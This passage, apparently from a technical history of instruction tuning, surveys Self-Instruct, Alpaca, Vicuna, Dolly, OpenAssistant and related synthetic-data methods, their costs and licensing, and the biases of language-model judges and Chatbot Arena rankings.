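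Simpler rules removed instructions that mentioned images or graphs, identical inputs with conflicting outputs, and outputs that repeated the input. The remaining instructions could then appear in later prompts. Once the pool was large enough, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on it with the usual loss, varying the prompt layout. Generating the data cost about $600, and fine-tuning cost $338.

### What GPT-3 wrote

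The process produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 instances, where an instance is one input and its output. The instructions averaged 16 words and the outputs 19. About 22% of the instructions were classification tasks, so a much smaller share called for short, fixed answers than in the academic datasets.

One of the researchers checked a random sample of 200 instructions, with one instance for each. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases and the input suited it in 79%, but the output was acceptable in only 58%. All three were valid in 54%.

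Some of the faults were absurd, as when GPT-3 answered "What is your salary?" with a fragment of Python code. Others were harder to spot. Asked how someone could buy a car with bitcoin without revealing his identity, GPT-3 gave a well-organised account of a transaction that would not work, because the seller signs the buyer's payment with the seller's own key.

### Results

Wang and colleagues first tested the models on the 119 held-out tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions, giving them only a description of each task. All the models in this table started from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The scores are ROUGE-L, on a scale of 0 to 100.

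| Instruction data | Score |
|---|---|
| None (plain GPT-3) | 6.8 |
| 50,000 examples from T0's data | 37.9 |
| Self-Instruct | 39.9 |
| OpenAI's private data (InstructGPT-001) | 40.8 |
| 50,000 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.5 |
| Self-Instruct and Super-NaturalInstructions | 51.6 |

Starting from 175 human-written tasks, Self-Instruct nearly matched InstructGPT-001, an early version that OpenAI had fine-tuned on human demonstrations. It also added two points to the score from training on Super-NaturalInstructions, whose training tasks closely resemble the test tasks.

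The jump from 6.8 to 39.9 overstates how much GPT-3 learned. Plain GPT-3 tended to write irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop, and the researchers set no rule to cut it off during this test. ROUGE-L penalises the extra words. In the earlier Super-NaturalInstructions experiments, GPT-3 had scored 45.0 on these tasks when its prompt included two worked examples. The two set-ups may differ in detail, but the result suggests that Self-Instruct, like FLAN, mostly made existing abilities easier to use.

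The second test used 252 new instructions closer to what people might ask of an assistant, such as writing an email or planning a road trip. Two of the researchers who wrote the instructions rated the answers without knowing which model produced each. GPT-3 tuned with Self-Instruct clearly beat GPT-3 tuned on T0's data or on Super-NaturalInstructions, and was five percentage points behind InstructGPT-001 in the share of acceptable answers. OpenAI's newer versions, InstructGPT-002 and 003, did considerably better.

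The raters were judging their own project, though they agreed well on which answers were acceptable (a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The test may also have favored the method, because the same group wrote both the seeds and the 252 instructions. The seeds were more similar to these instructions than to the academic tasks. The average ROUGE-L for the closest match was 0.34 with the instructions and 0.21 with the academic tasks.

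Ratings on the 252 instructions rose as the training set grew but almost levelled off after about 16,000 instructions. On the academic tasks, the gains levelled off after a few hundred.

### Why faulty data can still help

The examples helped even though nearly half of them had something wrong with them. Wang and colleagues pointed out that most of the faulty ones were still partly correct or in the right format. Even the wrong bitcoin answer addresses the question, gives its steps in order and ends, which is useful training for a model whose main failing is that it rambles.

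Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, measured how much a model can gain by learning only the answer format. They fine-tuned a 770-million-parameter T5 on Super-NaturalInstructions and tested it on unseen classification tasks. Before tuning, 27% of its answers were among the allowed labels. After training on one example of each training task, 97% were, and the share of correct answers rose from 13% to 43%. Random guessing among the allowed labels gets 42.6%, so the whole gain at that stage could have come from learning the format. With 200 examples per task, the model got 52% right, so it eventually learned more than the format.

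Kung and Peng also put wrong worked examples in the model's training prompts. With up to 50 training examples per task, the model did almost as well as it did with correct worked examples. This is weaker evidence about Self-Instruct than it may seem, because the model was still trained to produce correct answers.

The errors in the training data also came from GPT-3 itself. Training on a wrong answer that GPT-3 would have given anyway probably changes the model less than training on an equally wrong answer from another source. The features that all the answers share, such as brevity and relevance, push the model in a consistent direction.

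If this explanation is right, faulty data should stop helping once a model already knows how to respond. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) gives some support for this. It reports that fine-tuning GPT-4o, which already followed instructions well, on data that was only 10% incorrect dramatically reduced both its accuracy and its safety. GPT-4o had no format left to learn, so there was no benefit to offset the harm from the errors.

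### Better answers from a stronger model

If the outputs were the weakest part of the data, replacing them was an obvious improvement. Wang and colleagues kept the instructions and inputs GPT-3 had written but generated new outputs with InstructGPT-003, then the best general-purpose model available to them. GPT-3 fine-tuned on this version did 10% better in the human evaluation.

The Self-Instruct paper described this training on an OpenAI model's outputs as distillation. It was also imitation, since the researchers had only the text that the model returned. The change to the procedure was tiny, but the model being trained was now learning from a system that OpenAI had built with human answers and rankings. A few months later, Alpaca used a stronger OpenAI model for the whole pipeline.

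Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022) had used an already tuned model from the start. For *Unnatural Instructions*, they showed InstructGPT-002 three examples from Super-NaturalInstructions and had it write a fourth. From five such sets, or 15 examples in all, the model produced 68,478 more. It wrote instructions and inputs with some randomness, for variety, and then wrote each output by taking the most probable token at every step, for accuracy. It also rephrased the instructions, which brought the total to 240,670 examples. In a sample of 200 from the set before rephrasing, 56.5% were correct, slightly above Self-Instruct's 54%, though different people judged the two samples.

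Honovich and colleagues compared generated data with human-written data by fine-tuning the same 11-billion-parameter T5 on 64,000 examples of each. On the Super-NaturalInstructions test, the model trained on generated data scored 51.9 and the one trained on human data scored 54.0. On LMentry, a test of basic language skills in a different format, the model trained on generated data scored higher, 42.0 to 34.6. They estimated that a generated example cost two cents, compared with at least fifty cents for one from a human annotator.

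They also tested whether the stronger model was necessary, using training sets of 2,000 examples. When InstructGPT-002 wrote everything, the T5 model scored 48.7. When plain GPT-3 wrote the instructions and inputs, and InstructGPT-002 wrote only the outputs, the T5 model still scored 44.2. When GPT-3 wrote the outputs too, the score fell to 4.1. GPT-3 often began with the right answer and then repeated itself, and the T5 model would have learned to do the same.

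Yet Self-Instruct had trained successfully on GPT-3's own outputs. The difference probably lies in the prompts. Wang and colleagues showed GPT-3 examples of completed tasks before asking for an output, and stopped it as soon as it began a new line with "Task:". Honovich and colleagues gave it only the new task, and noted that some clean-up of the outputs might have solved the problem. So a base model could invent useful tasks with little help, but it needed more help to answer them. A stronger teacher removed that difficulty and gave better answers, which helps explain why imitation became so attractive.

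### Other ways to generate instructions

Self-Instruct did not control how hard its tasks were. *WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, which starts with easy instructions and has ChatGPT rewrite them. Five kinds of rewriting make an instruction harder, for example by adding a constraint or requiring more steps of reasoning, and a sixth produces a new, rarer instruction in the same field. Each rewrite can add only 10 to 20 words, so difficulty grows gradually. A rewrite counts as a failure if, among other things, ChatGPT's answer to it is short and contains the word "sorry".

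Four rounds expanded Alpaca's 52,000 instructions to 250,000. WizardLM, a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters trained on 70,000 of them, beat Vicuna in a human comparison. Against ChatGPT it won 28.0% of the time and lost 40.8%, but on the hardest instructions it won 42.9% and lost 35.0%. Raters chose the answer they preferred, which is a less reliable guide on hard questions. WizardLM introduced a new method for writing tasks, but it is also an imitation of ChatGPT, which wrote both the instructions and the answers.

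Two other projects avoided a stronger teacher. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues at Meta (2023) used human-written web passages as the answers and had a model write the instructions. They fine-tuned LLaMA on 3,200 human-written examples with input and output swapped, so that it learned to predict an instruction from its answer. It then wrote instructions for 502,133 passages. A second LLaMA model, fine-tuned on the same examples in the normal direction, scored the pairs out of five, and the researchers kept the best 41,821, about 8%.

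Adding more selected pairs kept improving the model, but adding more unselected ones didn't. With GPT-4 as the judge, the 65-billion-parameter version beat InstructGPT-003 in 84% of comparisons. The best rival of that size trained without a stronger model's help beat it in 72%.

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, used Self-Instruct to generate questions but changed how the model answered them. They gave LLaMA-65B a list of 16 principles, such as admitting that its knowledge is out of date, and five examples of an assistant deciding which principles applied before it replied. They then fine-tuned LLaMA on its own replies, with the principles and reasoning removed, so that it learned to answer that way without the long prompt. The whole process used fewer than 300 lines of human-written text.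 Sun and colleagues observed that Alpaca and Vicuna still depended on extensive human supervision, because the OpenAI models they learned from had required it.

### Synthetic instructions in 2025 and 2026

Model-written data is now a core part of fine-tuning, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The paper credits Self-Instruct with showing that small open-weight models can learn from data written by a stronger proprietary model. That describes Alpaca better, since Self-Instruct's main experiment did not use a stronger model. Self-Instruct is evidently now confused with the imitation projects that followed it.

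The original method now serves as a baseline for newer ones. In *CoT-Self-Instruct*, Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) had a model reason at length before writing each problem, and then work out the answer. The model then answered each problem several more times, and the researchers dropped any problem whose most common answer differed from the original. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the remaining problems by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for reaching the original answer. The averages below cover four tests of mathematics and science.

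| Training problems | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.1 |
| Plain Self-Instruct | 5,000 | 42.7 |
| s1k, a set of curated problems | 893 | 44.6 |
| Self-Instruct, with reasoning for the answers only | 5,000 | 49.5 |
| Reasoning for both problems and answers | 5,000 | 53.0 |
| The same, after the filter | 2,926 | 57.2 |

Better answers alone added almost seven points, and removing about two fifths of the problems added another four. Correctness matters more here than it did for GPT-3 in 2022, because if an answer in the data is wrong, training now rewards the model for being wrong.

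A second concern is difficulty, since a model learns little from problems that it always or never solves. Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Autodata*, built an agent that writes a question about a research paper and tries it on a weak model and a strong one. The agent keeps the question only if the strong model does well, the weak one does badly and the gap is at least 20 percentage points. Otherwise it tries again. Accepted questions took 6.6 rounds on average. A small model trained on 1,300 of these questions scored 0.63 on a test of the same kind, against 0.50 after training on questions from CoT-Self-Instruct. It also scored higher on CoT-Self-Instruct's own test, 0.77 against 0.73. One model, Kimi-K2.6, wrote the questions, scored the answers during training and graded the final test, so part of the gain may reflect that model's biases.

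*Absolute Zero* (2025) uses no seed tasks. One model both sets problems and solves them, and it is rewarded for setting problems it can learn from. But something outside the model still has to check the solutions. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes this as the general pattern, in which models generate their own tasks but the environment and the means of checking are fixed from outside.

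*FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) scaled instruction data up to the size of a pretraining dataset. It turned about 18 million real queries into templates, matched them to web documents and filled them in, producing over a billion instructions with answers. At least 80% of each answer had to come directly from the document. This method combines the templates of FLAN and T0 with Li and colleagues' idea of using human text as the answer. Models trained from scratch on these pairs gave better free-form answers than models trained on the same number of tokens from the original documents.

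Large developers now mix several of these techniques. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on its model of that name, describes building conversational training data from real users' prompts. GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best, and a model playing the user continued the conversation. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote many of the command-line tasks and also carried them out. This is distillation but not imitation in the sense used here, because the teachers are open-weight models.

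The checks have also become much stricter, at least where a computer can run them. NVIDIA compiled and tested generated code for graphics chips and discarded whatever failed. It also discarded attempts at repairing software in which the model never ran the tests or kept repeating the same steps, even if the attempt completed the task, so that the student model wouldn't learn to do the same. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes a similar process for coding tasks, in which an AI judge checks that the instruction, the reference solution and the automatic test agree, and repairs or rejects the task if they don't.

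## Training on a stronger model's answers: Alpaca and Vicuna

By the end of 2022, Self-Instruct had given outsiders a cheap way to produce instruction data, but its main experiment used GPT-3, which ran only on OpenAI's servers. In February 2023 Meta gave researchers access to LLaMA, a family of base models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. According to *LLaMA* (2023), the 13-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-3 at less than a tenth of its size. A university group could fine-tune the smaller versions on a single machine. By the end of March, two projects had each turned LLaMA into a chatbot by training it on text from OpenAI's models.

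### Alpaca

Five PhD students and three faculty members at Stanford released Alpaca on 13 March 2023. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues explained that academics had trouble studying instruction-following models because no model they could easily get came close to OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which the Self-Instruct paper called InstructGPT-003. The team fine-tuned LLaMA on data generated by text-davinci-003 using a simplified version of Self-Instruct.

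The Alpaca team kept Self-Instruct's 175 human-written seed tasks. GPT-3 had needed a separate prompt for each step, but text-davinci-003 could follow instructions, so a single prompt set out all the requirements. Willison (2023), in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, reprinted it in full. The prompt calls for 20 varied tasks that use different verbs and excludes anything a text model can't do, such as waking someone at five. Answers should be under 100 words. The list starts with three random seed tasks and their answers, and the model continues from number 4. A single request could therefore return more than a dozen finished examples.

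According to Stanford's notes on the code, the team also simplified the process by generating one example per instruction instead of two or three, and by no longer treating classification tasks separately. Presumably they expected a stronger model to manage without that separation.

The result was 52,000 examples for less than $500, or at most about a cent each. Self-Instruct's 82,439 examples had cost about $600, which is slightly less per example, although the notes describe the new set as much cheaper. The improvement was in the answers, which came from a stronger model and were on average more than twice as long as Self-Instruct's, according to *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang and colleagues' comparison of a dozen instruction datasets.

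Fine-tuning used the ordinary supervised loss and made three passes through the data in batches of 128 examples, or about 1,200 parameter updates. It took three hours on eight A100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips of the time, and cost less than $100. In a small blind comparison judged by the student authors, Alpaca did about as well as its teacher. It also learned its teacher's brevity, typically giving shorter answers than ChatGPT.

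Little of this was new. Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of the faculty members, called the dataset "just a combination of known ideas" in The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). The team's own engineering contribution was to simplify Self-Instruct enough that another group could rerun it in an afternoon.

### Why Stanford closed the demo

Stanford also put a public demo of Alpaca online. The demo used OpenAI's moderation tool to filter out harmful content and watermarked Alpaca's output with a statistical pattern in the choice of words, which others could detect with some probability. The team took the demo down on 21 March, eight days after Alpaca's release. It cited hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters", and added that the demo had mostly served its purpose.

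AI Business' *That Was Fast* (2023) attributed the closure to hallucination, meaning false output presented with confidence. Alpaca did give false answers, such as naming Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, although Dodoma had replaced it in 1974. But Taori and colleagues had published that example at launch, and they didn't mention false answers in their statement on the closure.

Their stated worry about filters is credible, since they had done no safety training. Wang and colleagues later prompted a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to produce hateful text about various groups, and it did so 85% of the time. After tuning on Alpaca's data, the model still did so 63% of the time.

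The data and code stayed public, so the closure did little to limit access. By 2 April, GitHub users had made more than 2,400 copies of the code, and one developer had released a version that could run on a Raspberry Pi, a $55 computer.

### Vicuna and Koala

Vicuna followed on 30 March. Its developers, a group called LMSYS, were nine students and three advisers from Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford, UC San Diego and MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes how they collected about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT, instead of generating their own data. They removed inappropriate or poor conversations and split long ones into segments.

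Like the customer prompts behind InstructGPT, these requests came from people with purposes of their own. In the copy of ShareGPT that Wang and colleagues examined, the examples were also much longer, averaging 3.2 exchanges, with answers more than five times as long as Alpaca's.

Conversations required a change to the training code, which LMSYS had taken over from Alpaca. Write *x*ₖ for the user's *k*-th message and *y*ₖ for the chatbot's reply, which has *n*ₖ tokens. For a conversation with *K* replies, the loss is

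$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{n_k}\log p_\theta\big(y_{k,t}\mid x_1,y_1,\dots,x_{k-1},y_{k-1},x_k,\;y_{k,1},\dots,y_{k,t-1}\big)$$

As before, the loss is computed only on the chatbot's tokens, but each reply now has the whole earlier conversation as context. If a user asks for a cover letter and then writes "make it shorter", the model learns to produce the second reply using the first letter as context. A model can't learn this from an Alpaca example, which contains only one request and one answer.

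LMSYS also raised the maximum length of a training example from 512 tokens to 2,048. A standard language model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text four times as long requires about sixteen times as many comparisons. LMSYS used two existing techniques to reduce memory use. Gradient checkpointing discards intermediate results and recomputes them when needed, and flash attention processes the comparisons in small blocks instead of storing them all at once.

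LMSYS said its dataset was 40 times the size of Alpaca's. That must refer to the amount of text, because Vicuna's 70,000 conversations are not many more than Alpaca's 52,000 examples. To afford training on this much text, the team rented spot instances, spare cloud machines that are cheap because the provider can take them back at any moment. A tool called SkyPilot restarted interrupted runs and moved them to wherever machines were available. This cut the cost of training the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna from about $1,000 to $300, and the 7-billion-parameter version from $500 to $140.

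Vicuna's engineering was more substantial than Alpaca's, though most of it was good use of existing tools. It also scaled up easily. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes a later version that used 125,000 conversations and whose longest training run took around two days on eight A100s. LMSYS published Vicuna's weights and code but had no plan to publish the conversations.

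The Berkeley AI Research lab (BAIR) was building a similar chatbot, Koala, at the same time and released it in early April. Koala was also a LLaMA model, and its terms of release covered data generated by OpenAI. All seven of its developers helped write *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, which appeared in May.

### What the price leaves out

Alpaca became known as the $600 chatbot and Vicuna as the $300 one. Those sums paid for the last step of a much longer process. Meta pretrained LLaMA on the same type of chip that Stanford used for fine-tuning, so we can compare the two stages directly:

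| Model | Pretraining LLaMA (GPU-hours) | Fine-tuning (GPU-hours) | Fine-tuning as a share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 82,432 | 24 | 0.03% |
| Vicuna 13B | 135,168 | about 192 | 0.14% |

Stanford paid up to $4.17 per GPU-hour, and LMSYS paid about $1.56 for spot instances. At those rates, pretraining LLaMA 7B would have cost about $130,000 to $340,000, not counting the work that led up to the run. Meta estimated that it used 2,048 A100s for about five months to develop the whole LLaMA family. That is at least six million GPU-hours, compared with 1.8 million for the final runs of all four sizes.

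The price also leaves out the cost of building the teacher model. OpenAI hasn't said what text-davinci-003 cost to build, but *LLaMA* gives pretraining figures for two other models as large as GPT-3: about 809,000 GPU-hours for Meta's OPT and 1.08 million for BLOOM, an open model from BigScience. If OpenAI's model needed a similar amount, its pretraining used more than 30,000 times as much computing as Alpaca's tuning, not counting the contractors' work on answers and rankings. Stanford paid $500 for some of that model's output. LMSYS's budget lists no data cost because ChatGPT's users had already generated the data.

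The $600 also excludes wages, although eight people worked on Alpaca for up to two months.

These omissions don't matter for estimating how quickly such models can multiply, because once Meta has released LLaMA and OpenAI is selling answers, the next group to build an Alpaca pays only a few hundred dollars. But that figure doesn't show what outsiders would have to spend to reach the same level alone. Hashimoto made a similar point to The Stanford Daily, saying that much of Alpaca's performance came from LLaMA and that the base model was "still a key bottleneck".

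Databricks, a data-software company, drew nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Hello Dolly*, Conover, Hayes and colleagues (2023) suggested that much of the improvement in models like ChatGPT might come from instruction data rather than from larger or better base models. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a two-year-old base model with 6 billion parameters, on Alpaca's data in 30 minutes on one machine. Before tuning, the model responded to a request for a love letter to Edgar Allan Poe with a rambling dialogue about Poe's career, but the tuned model, named Dolly, wrote a letter.

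Their examples show only that a weak base model can quickly learn to do what a user asks, not necessarily to do it well. When asked for five science fiction books, Dolly listed *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* twice. Conover and colleagues themselves said that the quality of the text was not what was notable. Wang and colleagues also found a twofold gap between base models tuned on the same data, which counts against the stronger claim.

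Generated data has since become better value for money. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026) puts the cost of a training conversation in which a model uses software tools at about 1.5 cents, including rejected attempts, or $75 for 5,000. This is slightly more than Stanford paid for one short answer, but each conversation has several turns and involves long descriptions of the tools. The teacher was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, so anyone with enough chips can run it without OpenAI's API.

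### Licences and terms of use

Taori and colleagues restricted Alpaca to academic research, partly because it lacked adequate safety measures. Their other two reasons were legal and applied equally to Vicuna and Koala.

Meta's licence for LLaMA allowed only noncommercial use, and Meta decided case by case who could have the weights. A fine-tuned LLaMA is a slightly altered copy of the original, so Stanford took the licence to cover Alpaca and asked Meta for guidance before releasing any weights. According to the model card for *Koala*, BAIR used a common workaround and published only the difference between Koala's parameters and LLaMA's, which is useless to anyone without LLaMA. Stanford later released Alpaca the same way.

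The second restriction came from OpenAI. Its terms of use, as Willison quoted them on the day of Alpaca's release, prohibited customers from using the service to develop "foundation models or other large scale models that compete with OpenAI". The wording in The Stanford Daily three weeks later refers to competing models of any size. It was unclear whether a free research model counted as competition, or whether a court would enforce the ban if it did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI alignment, told the newspaper that it was "a legal prospect that's never been tested".

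Vicuna's position was even less certain. Its developers had taken the conversations from a public website, and a contract between OpenAI and its customers doesn't obviously bind someone who later reads what those customers post. LMSYS still made its demo subject to LLaMA's licence, OpenAI's terms and ShareGPT's privacy practices, and asked readers to report any violations.

The uncertainty was a serious obstacle for a company that wanted to sell something. The question Databricks heard most often from people who tried Dolly was whether they could use it commercially. The company answered "probably not!", according to the announcement in *Free Dolly* (Stephen's Lighthouse, 2023).

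### Human-written alternatives

Databricks solved the problem by asking its own staff to write the data. In March and April 2023, more than 5,000 employees wrote about 15,000 instructions with answers. These covered types of request from the InstructGPT paper, such as brainstorming and summarising. The company released this dataset, Dolly 15k, for any use, including commercial. It also released Dolly 2.0, a version of the 12-billion-parameter base model Pythia fine-tuned on the dataset.

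Dolly 2.0 had a clean licence but was not a strong model. Databricks' *dolly-v2-12b Model Card* reports an average of 0.568 over seven standard tests, barely above the 0.560 of its base model. The first Dolly, half the size and tuned on Alpaca's data, averages 0.583, up from 0.566 for its base model, GPT-J. Databricks suspected that the size and composition of the new dataset explained Dolly 2.0's weaker results, but said it would need further study to be sure. The tests have fixed answer options, so they are weak evidence of how well either model writes an email. On writing, Databricks observed that Dolly 2.0 had lost some abilities of the untuned model, including writing well-formatted letters.

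OpenAssistant was far more ambitious. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, recruited more than 13,500 volunteers through a website. Volunteers did small tasks, such as writing a request, replying as the assistant, rating a message or ranking rival replies, and earned points on public leaderboards. A message could have several replies, and each reply several continuations, so the conversations formed trees. The volunteers produced most of the 161,443 messages, in 35 languages, and added 461,292 quality ratings. A small number of them contributed much of the data, and Kilcher and colleagues couldn't rule out that some volunteers had pasted in machine-written text.

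Models tuned on this data could please a judge without matching ChatGPT's abilities. One version of Falcon, an open base model with 40 billion parameters, was trained only on the best-ranked conversations. Its rating from head-to-head comparisons between chatbots was 1192, compared with 1110 for ChatGPT. But it scored 9% on HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, while ChatGPT scored 72%.

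Because these projects used different base models, their results don't show which data was best. Wang and colleagues tuned the same 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on each dataset. HumanEval here counts a problem as solved if any of ten attempts works, and AlpacaEval gives the percentage of the tuned model's answers that GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred to those from text-davinci-003.

| Tuning data | Source of the answers | Examples | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | AlpacaEval |
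|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 42.3 | 14.5 | 28.6 | – |
| Dolly 15k | Databricks staff | 15,011 | 45.6 | 18.0 | 31.0 | 13.7 |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | 34,795 | 43.3 | 15.0 | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 52,002 | 45.0 | 9.5 | 29.9 | 21.9 |
| ShareGPT | Mostly ChatGPT | 168,864 | 49.3 | 27.0 | 34.1 | 70.5 |

The volunteers' answers did much better than Alpaca's on open-ended requests, so outsiders didn't strictly need OpenAI's text to build a chatbot that GPT-4 rated highly. Length probably explains some of this advantage. Across all the datasets, the AlpacaEval score correlated at 0.96 with the number of different tokens in a model's answers, and OpenAssistant's answers were more than three times as long as Alpaca's. ShareGPT came first in every column, but it also had by far the most examples.

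Wang and colleagues also combined the best human-written datasets, including FLAN's, and then added three sources of text from OpenAI's models. This raised the average over six tests from 39.2 to 45.2. About 90% of the gain came from AlpacaEval and HumanEval, and one of the added sources contained only programming tasks. The larger mixture also had roughly twice as many examples, so we can't credit the whole improvement to OpenAI's models.

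Even so, the added text strongly affected GPT-4's ratings. GPT-4 gave a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA tuned on the larger mixture a higher score than a 65-billion-parameter one tuned only on human-written data, 48.6 against 43.4. But when Wang and colleagues asked people whether each answer was acceptable, the 65-billion-parameter model did better.

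## What the imitation models had and had not learned

The best-known claims about Alpaca and Vicuna came from human or AI judges who compared two chatbots' answers and said which was better. In spring 2023, many people concluded from these comparisons that a few hundred dollars was enough to build a model nearly as good as OpenAI's. Tests with checkable answers soon gave very different results.

### The claims of parity

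Taori and colleagues compared Alpaca with its teacher, text-davinci-003, on the everyday requests that the Self-Instruct team had written. The five student authors read pairs of answers without knowing which model had produced each. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89.

With only 179 decided comparisons, Alpaca's true win rate could have been anywhere from about 43% to 58%. The requests were also too easy. LMSYS pointed out that the best chatbots answered them well enough that people had trouble telling the answers apart. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that their evaluation might be limited in scale and diversity.

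LMSYS therefore had GPT-4 generate harder questions, ten in each of eight categories, including role play and programming. For each question, GPT-4 also compared Vicuna's answer with another chatbot's and scored both out of 10. Vicuna's scores added up to 638, which was 92% of ChatGPT's 693. The title of LMSYS's announcement gave this as "90%* ChatGPT Quality", and the asterisk led to a note calling the evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

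A ratio of marks out of ten is hard to interpret. Untuned LLaMA, which often failed to follow instructions, still averaged 6.4 when GPT-4 compared it with Vicuna. If a poor answer gets six, there is little room to separate a good chatbot from an excellent one. Vicuna's total also depended on its opponent. On the same 80 questions, it scored 638 against ChatGPT and 704 against Alpaca. LMSYS's simpler count is easier to understand. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer equal to or better than ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions.

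### Language models as judges

In its prompt, LMSYS gave GPT-4 the question and the two answers, labelled Assistant 1 and Assistant 2, and asked it to give each answer one score based on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, then explain the scores. LMSYS also told GPT-4 not to let the order of the answers affect its judgment.

The order of the answers still affected GPT-4's verdicts. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, reran the comparison on Vicuna's 80 questions and then swapped the answers. With GPT-4 as the judge, Vicuna beat ChatGPT on 41 questions when its answer came first and on 19 when it came second. GPT-4's verdicts conflicted on 37 of the 80 questions. With ChatGPT as the judge, the bias was larger and favored the second answer. Vicuna won on 2 questions when its answer came first and on 66 when it came second.

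When Vicuna's opponent was Alpaca, GPT-4 gave conflicting verdicts on only four questions. The order of the answers matters most when they are close in quality, which is also when someone might claim parity.

Wang, Li and colleagues proposed asking the judge for its explanation before its scores. A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that comes after a score can't influence that score. They also showed the judge each pair in both orders and averaged several sets of scores. These changes raised GPT-4's agreement with the majority verdict of three researchers from 52.7% to 62.5%. The individual researchers averaged 71.7%, though each researcher's own verdict counted toward the majority.

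LMSYS's follow-up study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, also tested whether models used as judges favour longer answers. The researchers took 23 answers containing numbered lists, had GPT-4 reword each list, and put the reworded copy in front of the original, which made the answer longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two. Crude padding evidently had little effect on GPT-4's judgments, but its ratings in *How Far Can Camels Go?* still rose closely with the length of the answers.

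GPT-4's most worrying weakness as a judge of imitation models was in mathematics. On ten problems, each judged with the answers in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. It could solve at least some of these problems when asked directly, but the answers it was judging misled it. When it first worked out its own solution and used that as a reference, the failures fell to three.

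### MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena

The same study introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 new questions, each with a follow-up. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. To check GPT-4's verdicts, LMSYS recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare answers from six models. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with them 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. GPT-4's agreement with people fell to about 70% when the two models being compared were closely matched. So GPT-4's verdicts are a fairly good substitute for people's preferences, but those include preferences for answers whose mistakes people didn't notice.

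The researchers also ran several models on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. In this table, GPT-4 gave the MT-Bench scores, which are out of 10.

| Model | MT-Bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B | 2.61 | 47.0 |
| Alpaca 13B | 4.53 | 48.1 |
| Vicuna 13B | 6.39 | 52.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.94 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4 | 8.99 | 86.4 |

A useful way to read such results is to ask how much of the gap between the base model and the teacher the student has closed:

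$$g = \frac{\text{student} - \text{base}}{\text{teacher} - \text{base}}$$

A student's score is the fraction of the original gap to its teacher that it closed, so it is 0 if the student learned nothing, 1 if it equals the teacher and negative if it got worse. With GPT-3.5, which powered ChatGPT, as the teacher, Vicuna closed 3.78 of 5.33 points on MT-Bench, or 71%, and 5.1 of 23 points on MMLU, or 22%. Vicuna also did worse in some MT-Bench subjects than in others. It won 47.5% of its comparisons with other models on humanities questions, not far behind GPT-3.5's 53.8%, but only 18.0% in mathematics, where GPT-3.5 won 63.8%.

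The gap was even clearer in comparisons with a stronger model. AlpacaEval 2.0, a later benchmark, compares each model with GPT-4 Turbo. *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) lists win rates of 2.59% for the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca and 4.16% for the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna.

Chatbot Arena, which LMSYS opened to the public in spring 2023, collects comparisons on a much larger scale. A visitor types any question, reads answers from two unnamed models, votes, and only then sees the names. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe how the site turns votes into a ranking. It gives each model *m* a strength ξ_m and assumes that

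$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\xi_{m'} - \xi_m}}$$

Two models of equal strength each get half the votes. A lead of 1 in strength gives the stronger model 73% of the votes, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. The site estimates the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes, so it can rank two models that have rarely been compared directly. The site had about 240,000 votes by January 2024 and more than three million by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

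The Arena solved the problems of tiny samples and of researchers judging their own work. But visitors still vote for the answer they like, and nobody checks whether it is true.

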